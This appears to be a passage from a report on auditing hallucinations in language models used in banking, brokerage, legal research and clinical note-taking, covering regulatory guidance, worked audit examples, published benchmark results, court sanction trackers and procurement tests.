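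OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from another consultancy, still described the request as planned. It also said that international approaches to AI risk were increasingly diverging, so a bank that operates in several countries can't assume that one audit schedule will satisfy all of its supervisors.

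In November the OCC addressed part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the term adopted in a recent executive order. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

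The framework's advice on timing suits hallucination audits well. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when a material change occurs. How often it checks may depend on how fast the system changes and whether it relies on a supplier's continuously updated model. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A control chart tracks average performance, but rare events need the separate searches and single-case rules that the invented company uses for severe errors.

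*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

### Brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, published its annual oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reported that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

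FINRA's main new concern is AI agents, which can carry out several steps with little human checking and compound hallucinated errors. Suppose an agent reads the wrong interest rate from a document, uses it to calculate a payment, and writes to the client with the result. An auditor who grades only the letter would find one wrong figure but could miss where it came from, so the team has to grade the intermediate steps too. FINRA suggests keeping detailed activity logs, which would let the team do this. It also suggests blocking agents' access to systems for trading, payments or account changes, and making clear who has the authority to shut agents down.

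### Binding duties and advice

None of these documents requires hallucination audits or sets an interval for them. SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It bases the timing and frequency of validation on the model's purpose, how often the model changes and what data are available. The OCC bulletin cites a 2025 clarification that even the older guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year. Morrison Foerster describes the November framework as also non-binding.

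FINRA wrote in the introduction to its 2026 report that the report created no new legal requirements and that firms need not adopt practices in it that go beyond existing law and rules. Law firms still advised their clients to act on it. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) told firms that FINRA expected them to adapt their written supervisory procedures to their technology, and Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommended stronger testing and monitoring.

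The binding duties come from laws that already apply to banks and brokers, whether or not they use AI. According to the Federal Reserve's text, regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A bank that never tested its chatbot could therefore face regulatory action over what the chatbot told customers, even if no rule set a date for testing it.

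FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a set of instructions for bank examiners written before the guidance changed, is a practical template for an internal policy. It refers to requirements for how often to monitor (which may depend on risk), accuracy targets, and what to do if performance gets worse. A bank could apply these to a language model and choose the audit frequency from the expected delay before an alarm. If the bank can tolerate 250 extra bad answers in that time, a weekly sample of 200 would be about right for the invented assistant, and a quarterly audit would be far too slow.

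### Checking financial answers

Financial answers can be checked against the figures companies publish in official filings, but a number that appears in a filing can still be wrong in the answer. Suppose a company's annual report contains these figures, in thousands of dollars.

| Year to 30 June (invented) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 450,000 | 482,000 |
| Operating profit | 49,500 | 57,840 |

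When asked how the company did, an assistant answers, "Revenue rose 7.1% to $482,000 in 2026, and the operating margin rose by 1% to 12%." The operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue. The auditor traces each figure to the filing and repeats each calculation.

| Claim | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 7.1% | (482,000 − 450,000) ÷ 450,000 = 7.1% | Sound |
| Revenue was $482,000 | The amounts are in thousands, so it was $482 million | Hallucinated |
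| The margin was 12% | 57,840 ÷ 482,000 = 12.0% | Sound |
| The margin rose by 1% | It rose from 11% to 12%, which is one percentage point, or 9.1% | Hallucinated |

Software that only searched the filing for "482,000" would find it and approve the second claim, so the answer key has to record the unit and currency with every number. For calculated figures, it also has to include the formula and the usual tolerance for rounding.

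The reviewer should check the period separately. The assistant wrote "in 2026", but the company's financial year ran from July 2025 to June 2026. An analyst who compared its revenue with that of a competitor that reports by calendar year would be comparing periods that share only six months. The reviewer should mark the claim as sound only if the question or the answer makes clear that "2026" means the financial year.

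Companies also revise earlier figures. If this one sold a division and later restated its 2025 revenue as $440 million, growth in 2026 would be 9.5% instead of 7.1%, provided the 2026 figure stayed the same. Official filings would support both growth rates, so the answer key has to name the filing and its date. The outdated growth rate is a more dangerous error than revenue that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, because an employee would probably notice the wrong revenue but few would question 7.1%.

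Some measures have no single correct value. Two companies may both report an "adjusted profit" but leave out different costs. The answer key should give the definition used in the filing, and reviewers should reject any answer that compares the two companies without mentioning the difference.

General test results can't replace these checks. OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5 Instant on high-stakes prompts, for example, combined finance with medicine and law, so a bank can't tell from it what the error rate is for finance or how often the model mistakes thousands for millions. A bank can measure both by drawing questions from its own log, working out the answers from the filings, and recording errors of unit, period and calculation separately. If most errors involve units, it could use ordinary software to convert every table to a standard unit before the model reads it.

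## How law audits research tools and court filings

An auditor can usually trace a financial answer to one figure in one filing, but a legal answer often depends on a long court decision that a later court may have rejected. Lawyers are personally responsible for what they submit to court, so judges' rulings have become a public record of hallucinations that nobody caught before filing.

### What can be wrong with a citation

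In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court rulings on such filings, records that the lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

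A made-up case is the easiest fault to find, and software does most of the checking. The other three faults take more of a lawyer's time.

| Fault | What software can do | What a lawyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look it up in a database of decisions | Look elsewhere for cases the database lacks |
| The quotation is invented | Search the decision for the words | Check whose words they are |
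| The case is real but does not support the point | Suggest passages to read | Read the decision |
| The case is no longer good law | Flag later decisions that overturned or weakened it | Decide whether the change affects the point |

Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a free lookup service for detecting citations to cases that don't exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the developer version compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. It flags those it can't find, but a match proves only that the case exists.

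*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal research tools, gives examples of errors that simple software would miss. One tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. Much of that wording appears in the decision, so a text search would find it, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner. Another answer cited the Supreme Court for a rule about fraudulent loans when the Supreme Court had held the opposite.

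Lawyers check for the fourth fault with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. This check can fail too. When asked about abortion restrictions, one tool gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It linked to a different case that described the old test but had not itself been overturned, so a citator might have shown no warning.

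Correcting one error in a filing can leave another in place. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer corrected the filing by removing the quotation marks, but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

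### The Stanford test of research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three products that fetch legal documents and write answers from them: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The two companies dominate US legal research. In some of their marketing, they had promised "hallucination-free" citations or claimed that fetching documents avoided hallucinations.

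The researchers used 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including some from bar exam practice
- 70 on points that differ between courts or had changed recently
- 22 that contained a false assumption
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not keep only those that made the tools look bad. They then pasted each question into the products by hand.

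Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Norman and colleagues' definition, which includes unsourced statements, would have produced higher rates. LexisNexis's promise relied on a much narrower definition, which its tool met because its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

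Three people with legal training graded the responses. A fourth regraded a random sample of 48 using only the written rules and agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them. The kappa was 0.77, the same as for the two reviewers in the invented audit. This suggests the rules were clear, although the sample covered only 48 of roughly 800 responses.

| Product, as tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
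|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often per question, but the last column, calculated from the others, shows that a lawyer had much less reason to trust a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI.

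Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If the two tools had been equally reliable per word and their errors independent, about 31% of Westlaw's complete answers would have contained a hallucination. The actual figure was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the gap.

The researchers also ran GPT-4 without a search tool, and it hallucinated more than all three products. These rates are poor estimates of what lawyers saw in daily use, because the test had only 202 questions and the researchers chose them to be varied and challenging rather than drawing them from lawyers' logs. The 95% interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw. But hallucination rates were also high on ordinary legal research, and accuracy was highest on trick questions with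 false assumptions.

### The dispute over which product they tested

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, drew the objection that the researchers had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. They tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles about legal practice written by the company's own lawyers, but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searches court decisions and statutes.

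According to a footnote in the preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after their first results came out. They ran the same questions on it between 23 and 27 May and added the results within days. The Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, the Thomson Reuters product they had tested first. The researchers defended their original choice by pointing out that Thomson Reuters had marketed Ask Practical Law AI for general legal research.

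The objection was fair about the incomplete answers, because a tool can't cite decisions it can't access. But lack of access doesn't excuse the hallucinations, since the tool could have declined to answer those questions too.

All of these results describe products from spring 2024, so a lawyer choosing a tool now needs newer figures. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests ended in April, before the study was public. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted 17% to 33% in the present tense as the rate at which such systems hallucinate.

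### The Vals legal reports

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has published two reports on legal products. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) describes the first, which covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, and graded the responses automatically against reference answers. LexisNexis withdrew its tool from the sections studied.

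The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, followed in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered them, as did ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had produced it.

The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the specialist products, but the specialist products scored about six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. All but one of the participants did significantly worse on questions that covered more than one jurisdiction.

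These scores are not hallucination rates. Graders awarded up to three points for accuracy, so an average of 80% could mean that 80% of answers were perfect and the rest scored zero, or that 40% were perfect and 60% lost one point each for minor errors. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, citations 40% and presentation 10%. An otherwise perfect answer that also cited an irrelevant case would get one of the three citation points and still score about 73%. The lawyers also lost points for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, and they had fewer scores of zero than the products did.

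The study doesn't cover the most widely used tools. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets any company withdraw before it publishes, which may be the only way to get companies to take part. But companies with poor results can then keep them out of the study, so the published scores may be higher than those of the market as a whole.

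### No credit for a material hallucination

The newest tests give models whole legal tasks. Harvey, a legal AI company, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes an example in which a model reads the contracts of a company up for sale and writes a memo on the risks of the deal. The memo must meet all 57 criteria to pass.

Counting a task as complete only when every criterion is met makes scores look very low. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a run of the benchmark from November, ranks Gemini 4 Argon first. The model met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. If every task had 57 criteria and each had an independent 96.3% chance of being met, only about 12% of tasks would be completed. The actual rate is higher at least partly because missed criteria tend to occur in the same tasks.

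That version has no separate rule for hallucinations, so a memo could meet every criterion and still contain an invented clause. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* checks all finished work against the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination. A hallucination is material only if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, so minor errors do not affect the score. Artificial Analysis added the rule because Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly influence which work lawyers prefer.

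| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Muse Spark meets more criteria than the leader but scores less than half as much, probably because of its many hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra has very few hallucinations but misses more criteria than Muse Spark, so their scores are almost the same. The leader scores only 20.8%, but it averages 0.03 hallucinations per task, so at most about four of the 120 tasks can contain one.

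The zero-credit rule, like a count of bad answers, is useful for deciding whether people can rely on the work, but it can hide progress that an average rate would show. If a developer cut Muse Spark's hallucinations from an average of 1.68 per task to exactly one in every task, the model's score would fall to zero.

Thomson Reuters (2026) objects to scores based only on yes-or-no criteria because they can hide failures that an experienced lawyer would notice. The company was promoting its own benchmark, but the objection is sound. LAB-AA's hallucination check compares output with the supplied documents, so it can't establish that a case is still good law unless those documents show it.

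### Counting cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 cases as of 23 November. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

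The database has 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, but this count doesn't give a hallucination rate because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. The rate would be about 0.4% if there were 100,000 such filings and 0.04% if there were a million. If courts noticed just one bad filing in ten, both rates would be ten times as high.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI use. Software that looks for such signs misses some AI-written text and wrongly flags some human-written text, and a filing written with AI may be entirely correct.

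Detection is also uneven, because an error is counted only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and someone finds that decision. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed were from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that US coverage is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get. The US share therefore doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless than others. The mix of error types may also be skewed, because invented citations, the most common type in Social Science Space's analysis of the data up to December 2025, are also the easiest to prove.

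Counts also depend on what they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a barrister's list that reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October. A month later, a search of published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). The two counts cover different places, periods and kinds of case, so they don't contradict each other.

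The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but the latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light. Courts may also be missing errors that are harder to spot than an invented case.

### Duties to clients and courts

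Lawyers in the United States had a duty to check citations before AI existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. The judge in *Mata* wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

Formal Opinion 512, issued by the American Bar Association's ethics committee in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under this advisory opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much of its output they have to check depends on the tool and the task. Auditing a tool beforehand can reduce that checking. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts may not need to check every one if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller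 set of contracts and found them accurate.

The opinion requires lawyers to review all AI output, including citations, before they submit it to a court, so checking a sample isn't enough. They must also correct errors, which include misleading arguments and failing to cite a decision that the court has to follow. Lawyers can't find a missing decision by checking only the citations already in a brief.

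Magesh and colleagues note that by May 2024 more than 25 US federal judges had issued orders on disclosing or limiting AI use. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one southern state's court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule is easier to enforce than a duty to disclose AI use, because nobody has to prove how an error occurred.

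In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part and could not explain where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline without deciding whether AI was involved. Another public tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

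Penalties can go beyond a fine. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs because three filings contained fictitious citations and holdings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

### Before buying, after updates and before filing

A law firm should test a research tool before buying it, using questions its lawyers have already answered and checked. The set should cover overturned cases and differences between courts, and include questions with false assumptions. About 200 questions are enough to distinguish a tool that hallucinates 17% of the time from one that does so 33% of the time, but far too few to distinguish 17% from 20%. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the large firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without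 developing definite measures, because checking the output took so much effort. A smaller firm could limit its test to the two or three areas of law it practises most.

When the supplier changes the product, the firm should recheck its answer key and then repeat the test. An answer about abortion restrictions that was right in 2021 would have been wrong by the end of 2022. The contract should allow the firm to run these tests, since the Stanford researchers had to ask repeatedly for access.

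Neither test replaces checking the citations before filing. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and the tool gets 1% of citations wrong. If the errors are independent, about 26% of briefs like this will contain at least one wrong citation. If a brief has one bad citation, checking ten of the 30 at random would find it only a third of the time, so someone has to check all 30.

Software can look up every case and search for every quotation within minutes, but a lawyer must still open each decision, read the passage cited as support, and check the decision's later history. If this takes ten minutes per citation, 30 citations take five hours. That may offset much of the time the tool saved, so the firm should count those hours when deciding whether to buy it. The lawyer must also search separately for decisions the tool left out, especially those that favour the other side.

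## How medicine audits summaries, notes and advice

A medical note describes a conversation that usually only the doctor and the patient heard. AI note-taking tools, known as scribes, record the conversation and use a language model to write the note. The recording lets reviewers check the note against what people said. Reviewers have to look for statements in the note that nobody made and important statements that it leaves out.

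### Grading 13,000 sentences

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest manual check of such notes. They worked for Tortus AI, which develops a scribe, and wanted to know which instructions and processing steps produced the safest notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly from a public set of mock general practice appointments. They used GPT-4, which has since been superseded.

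The grading took five steps:

1. The model wrote a note from the transcript of the consultation.
2. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, compared every sentence of the note with the transcript and marked unsupported ones as hallucinated.
3. They then went through the transcript and marked any medically relevant sentence that was missing from the note as an omission.
4. They graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and otherwise as minor.
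5. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate.

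Asgari and colleagues point out that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, meaning that it could have changed a patient's care. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. An audit that counted only hallucinations would have missed 77% of the major errors, and it would also have favoured a tool that wrote very short notes.

Of the hallucinated sentences, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations of something relevant. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause nobody had mentioned. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note with instructions for colleagues and the patient on what to do next.

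The 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups, so it isn't the error rate of any product. One set-up that the researchers rejected produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and clinicians wrote the notes in another experiment.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different definitions of hallucination can account for some of this range. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a 2026 study of rehabilitation notes, reviewers classed 9.0% of 1,190 phrases as hallucinations and another 19.7% as deductions. An auditor who counted unsupported deductions as hallucinations could have reported a rate as high as 28.7% for the same notes.

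### What changing the instructions did

The Tortus researchers changed the prompt or the workflow, had doctors grade the new notes, and used the results to choose the next change. Each count below covers 25 notes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific writing rules | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extra step that lists the facts first | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
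| Clearer rules for notes in a fixed data format | 4 → 3 (including minor ones) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

In the first comparison, the old prompt included a warning that every decision was "life or death". The new one replaced that warning with specific rules, such as noting when the patient did not have an important symptom and writing "unknown" when the transcript gave no answer. Several things changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

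In the second change, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose sixfold, and the researchers abandoned the idea.

With only 25 notes per version, some of these differences could be due to chance. If two versions were equally prone to major hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 38% of the time. A split as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about 2% of the time, and one as uneven as 4 to 25 about 0.01% of the time. These figures treat errors as independent, so they overstate the evidence if errors cluster in a few notes. The sample was large enough to detect a disastrous change but too small to confirm the improvement in major hallucinations. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is still compatible with a true rate of up to 11% of notes.

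Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than people do. They rely on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The version with no major omissions averaged 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions of any severity. Those averages are lower, but the two studies used different graders. When the Tortus team had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

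### A claim of one in 100,000

In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's announcement (2024), at least four major hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

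The state's investigators found the figures "likely inaccurate", but the announcement includes no measured rate to replace them. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and, according to HIPAA Journal, stood by its figure.

The company paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to National Law Review. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) lists Pieces' duties, which run through 2029. Pieces must clearly disclose its accuracy measures and any harms it knows of or could reasonably know of, and it must not make unsubstantiated claims. It must also explain its measures or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

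The claim would take an enormous amount of evidence to support. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires

3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000

randomly chosen items without a single failure. At five minutes per item, that is 25,000 hours of checking, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one reviewer. If the reviewers find one severe hallucination, the number of items rises to about 474,000. Even a product with a true rate of one in a million would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 items.

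Pieces had enough material, since Fierce Healthcare reports that the company had produced 5.4 million summaries. An automated judge could read 300,000 of them, and people could check only those it flagged. But the team would need to know what share of severe hallucinations the judge misses. If it misses one in five, the team needs 375,000 summaries. Measuring that share takes a large collection of severe hallucinations, which are very rare if the company's claim is true.

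A hospital would also need to ask what the 100,000 refers to. If it means sentences, and each summary has 29 of them like the average note in the Tortus study, a rate of 1 in 100,000 is one severe hallucination in about 3,500 summaries. In that study, 0.65% of sentences contained a major hallucination, about 650 times the advertised limit. The software and definitions were different, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask for the counts.

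### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before approving 20 vendors to sell them to health-care providers. It gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes the vendors sent back. The Auditor General of Ontario published the results in May 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*.

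| Fault in the notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 of 20 |
| Named a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one note | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

Some notes recorded "no masses found" although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses, and others added blood tests or a referral for therapy. The Auditor General counted wrong drugs separately from hallucinations, but a wrong drug is also a hallucination under the definition used for the document assistant. By that definition, at least 12 of the 20 vendors' tools hallucinated.

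These are shares of vendors, not notes. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, the nine vendors that invented information did so in 9 to 18 of the 40 notes, or 23% to 45%. Two notes are also far too few to show that a product doesn't hallucinate. A scribe that hallucinated in 30% of its notes would have a 49% chance of producing two without hallucinations.

The vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General warned that the vendors could have processed each recording several times. If the vendor of the scribe with the 30% rate processed each recording five times and submitted the best note, both of its notes would almost certainly be free of hallucinations.

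The results had little effect on which vendors were approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scored stage, or 4%, compared with 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario. The pass mark was 371 points and there was no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still be approved.

Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tools dated from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that "every serious deployment" assumes a clinician will review the notes. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told CHCH that the errors arose only in testing. Both are right that the results don't give the error rate of signed notes today. But Supply Ontario used those results to approve the tools, and an outdated test should be replaced with a new one.

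In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use AI scribes argued that the most significant finding was the agency's reliance on vendor information that nobody had independently verified. The accuracy test had the same weakness because the evaluators never saw the software running.

The audit has led to promises about future purchases, and none of its recommendations would withdraw the 20 approvals. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight but agreed to set minimum scores in the technical stage. It will consider live demonstrations and will ask vendors whether a scribe could require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note.

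### Tests with invented diseases

An auditor can also invent a disease, drug or finding and see whether a model treats it as real. The auditor knows from the start that any treatment the model describes for an invented disease is wrong.

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They put two blog posts and two research reports about it online, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one report stated that the entire paper was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search service, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000,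 according to NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition*.

Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from descriptions of symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when given symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling out everything else. A patient who described sore eyes was therefore much less likely to see the false diagnosis than someone who asked about bixonimania by name.

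The experiment tested whether false text on the web would reach users, so the chatbots were partly repeating a bad source. HalluLens would therefore not count these answers as hallucinations, though an audit against verified facts would. The published accounts don't give the number of questions asked, so they provide no error rate. Bixonimania is also of little use for testing now, because a model can learn from its Wikipedia page that this disease is fake without getting better at recognising other invented ones.

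In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) describe a controlled test in which they asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 contained an invented detail, such as a brand of brace or a measurement, and 55 did not. They classed an answer as clinically consequential if acting on it could change a patient's treatment.

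| Questions | Answers | Clinically consequential errors |
|---|---|---|
| With an invented element | 225 | 60 (26.7%) |
| Without one | 275 | 5 (1.8%) |
| All | 500 | 65 (13.0%) |

The coding rules account for part of this gap, because reviewers could record an invented treatment protocol only in answers to questions with an invented element. The 13.0% also depends on the researchers' decision to put falsehoods in 45% of the questions. If 1% of clinicians' questions had a false premise and the rates for each type stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 2%. Nobody knows the real share of questions with false premises, and Allaf and Ozcan warn readers not to treat their results as rates in ordinary use.

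They also counted every kind of hallucination and found at least one in 89.8% of answers. Most involved references they could not verify. In 78 answers, the only fault was that the reference lookup software had failed to complete its search. Excluding those answers lowers the rate to 74.2%, still almost six times the rate of clinically consequential errors.

A patient's record can also contain false statements. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that placed false recommendations in discharge notes and suggests that hospitals use its data as a stress test. A summary that repeats such a recommendation is faithful to the record, so this test measures whether the tool accepts false statements in the record.

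Tests with planted falsehoods help auditors compare versions of a tool and find dangerous behaviour that a random sample would rarely include. The tests should also contain questions about real but rare diseases, because otherwise a model that labelled every unfamiliar disease as fake would get a perfect score. Auditors should report these results separately from the hallucination rate.

### Which tools count as medical devices

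According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software that helps clinicians make decisions is exempt from US medical device rules if it meets four conditions in a 2016 law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of those conditions in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. The other three conditions, as outlined by CITI Program, are that it works from medical information such as patient data and trusted references, supports the clinician's decision without driving it, and lets the clinician understand the reasons for its advice. Tools for patients and caregivers generally count as devices.

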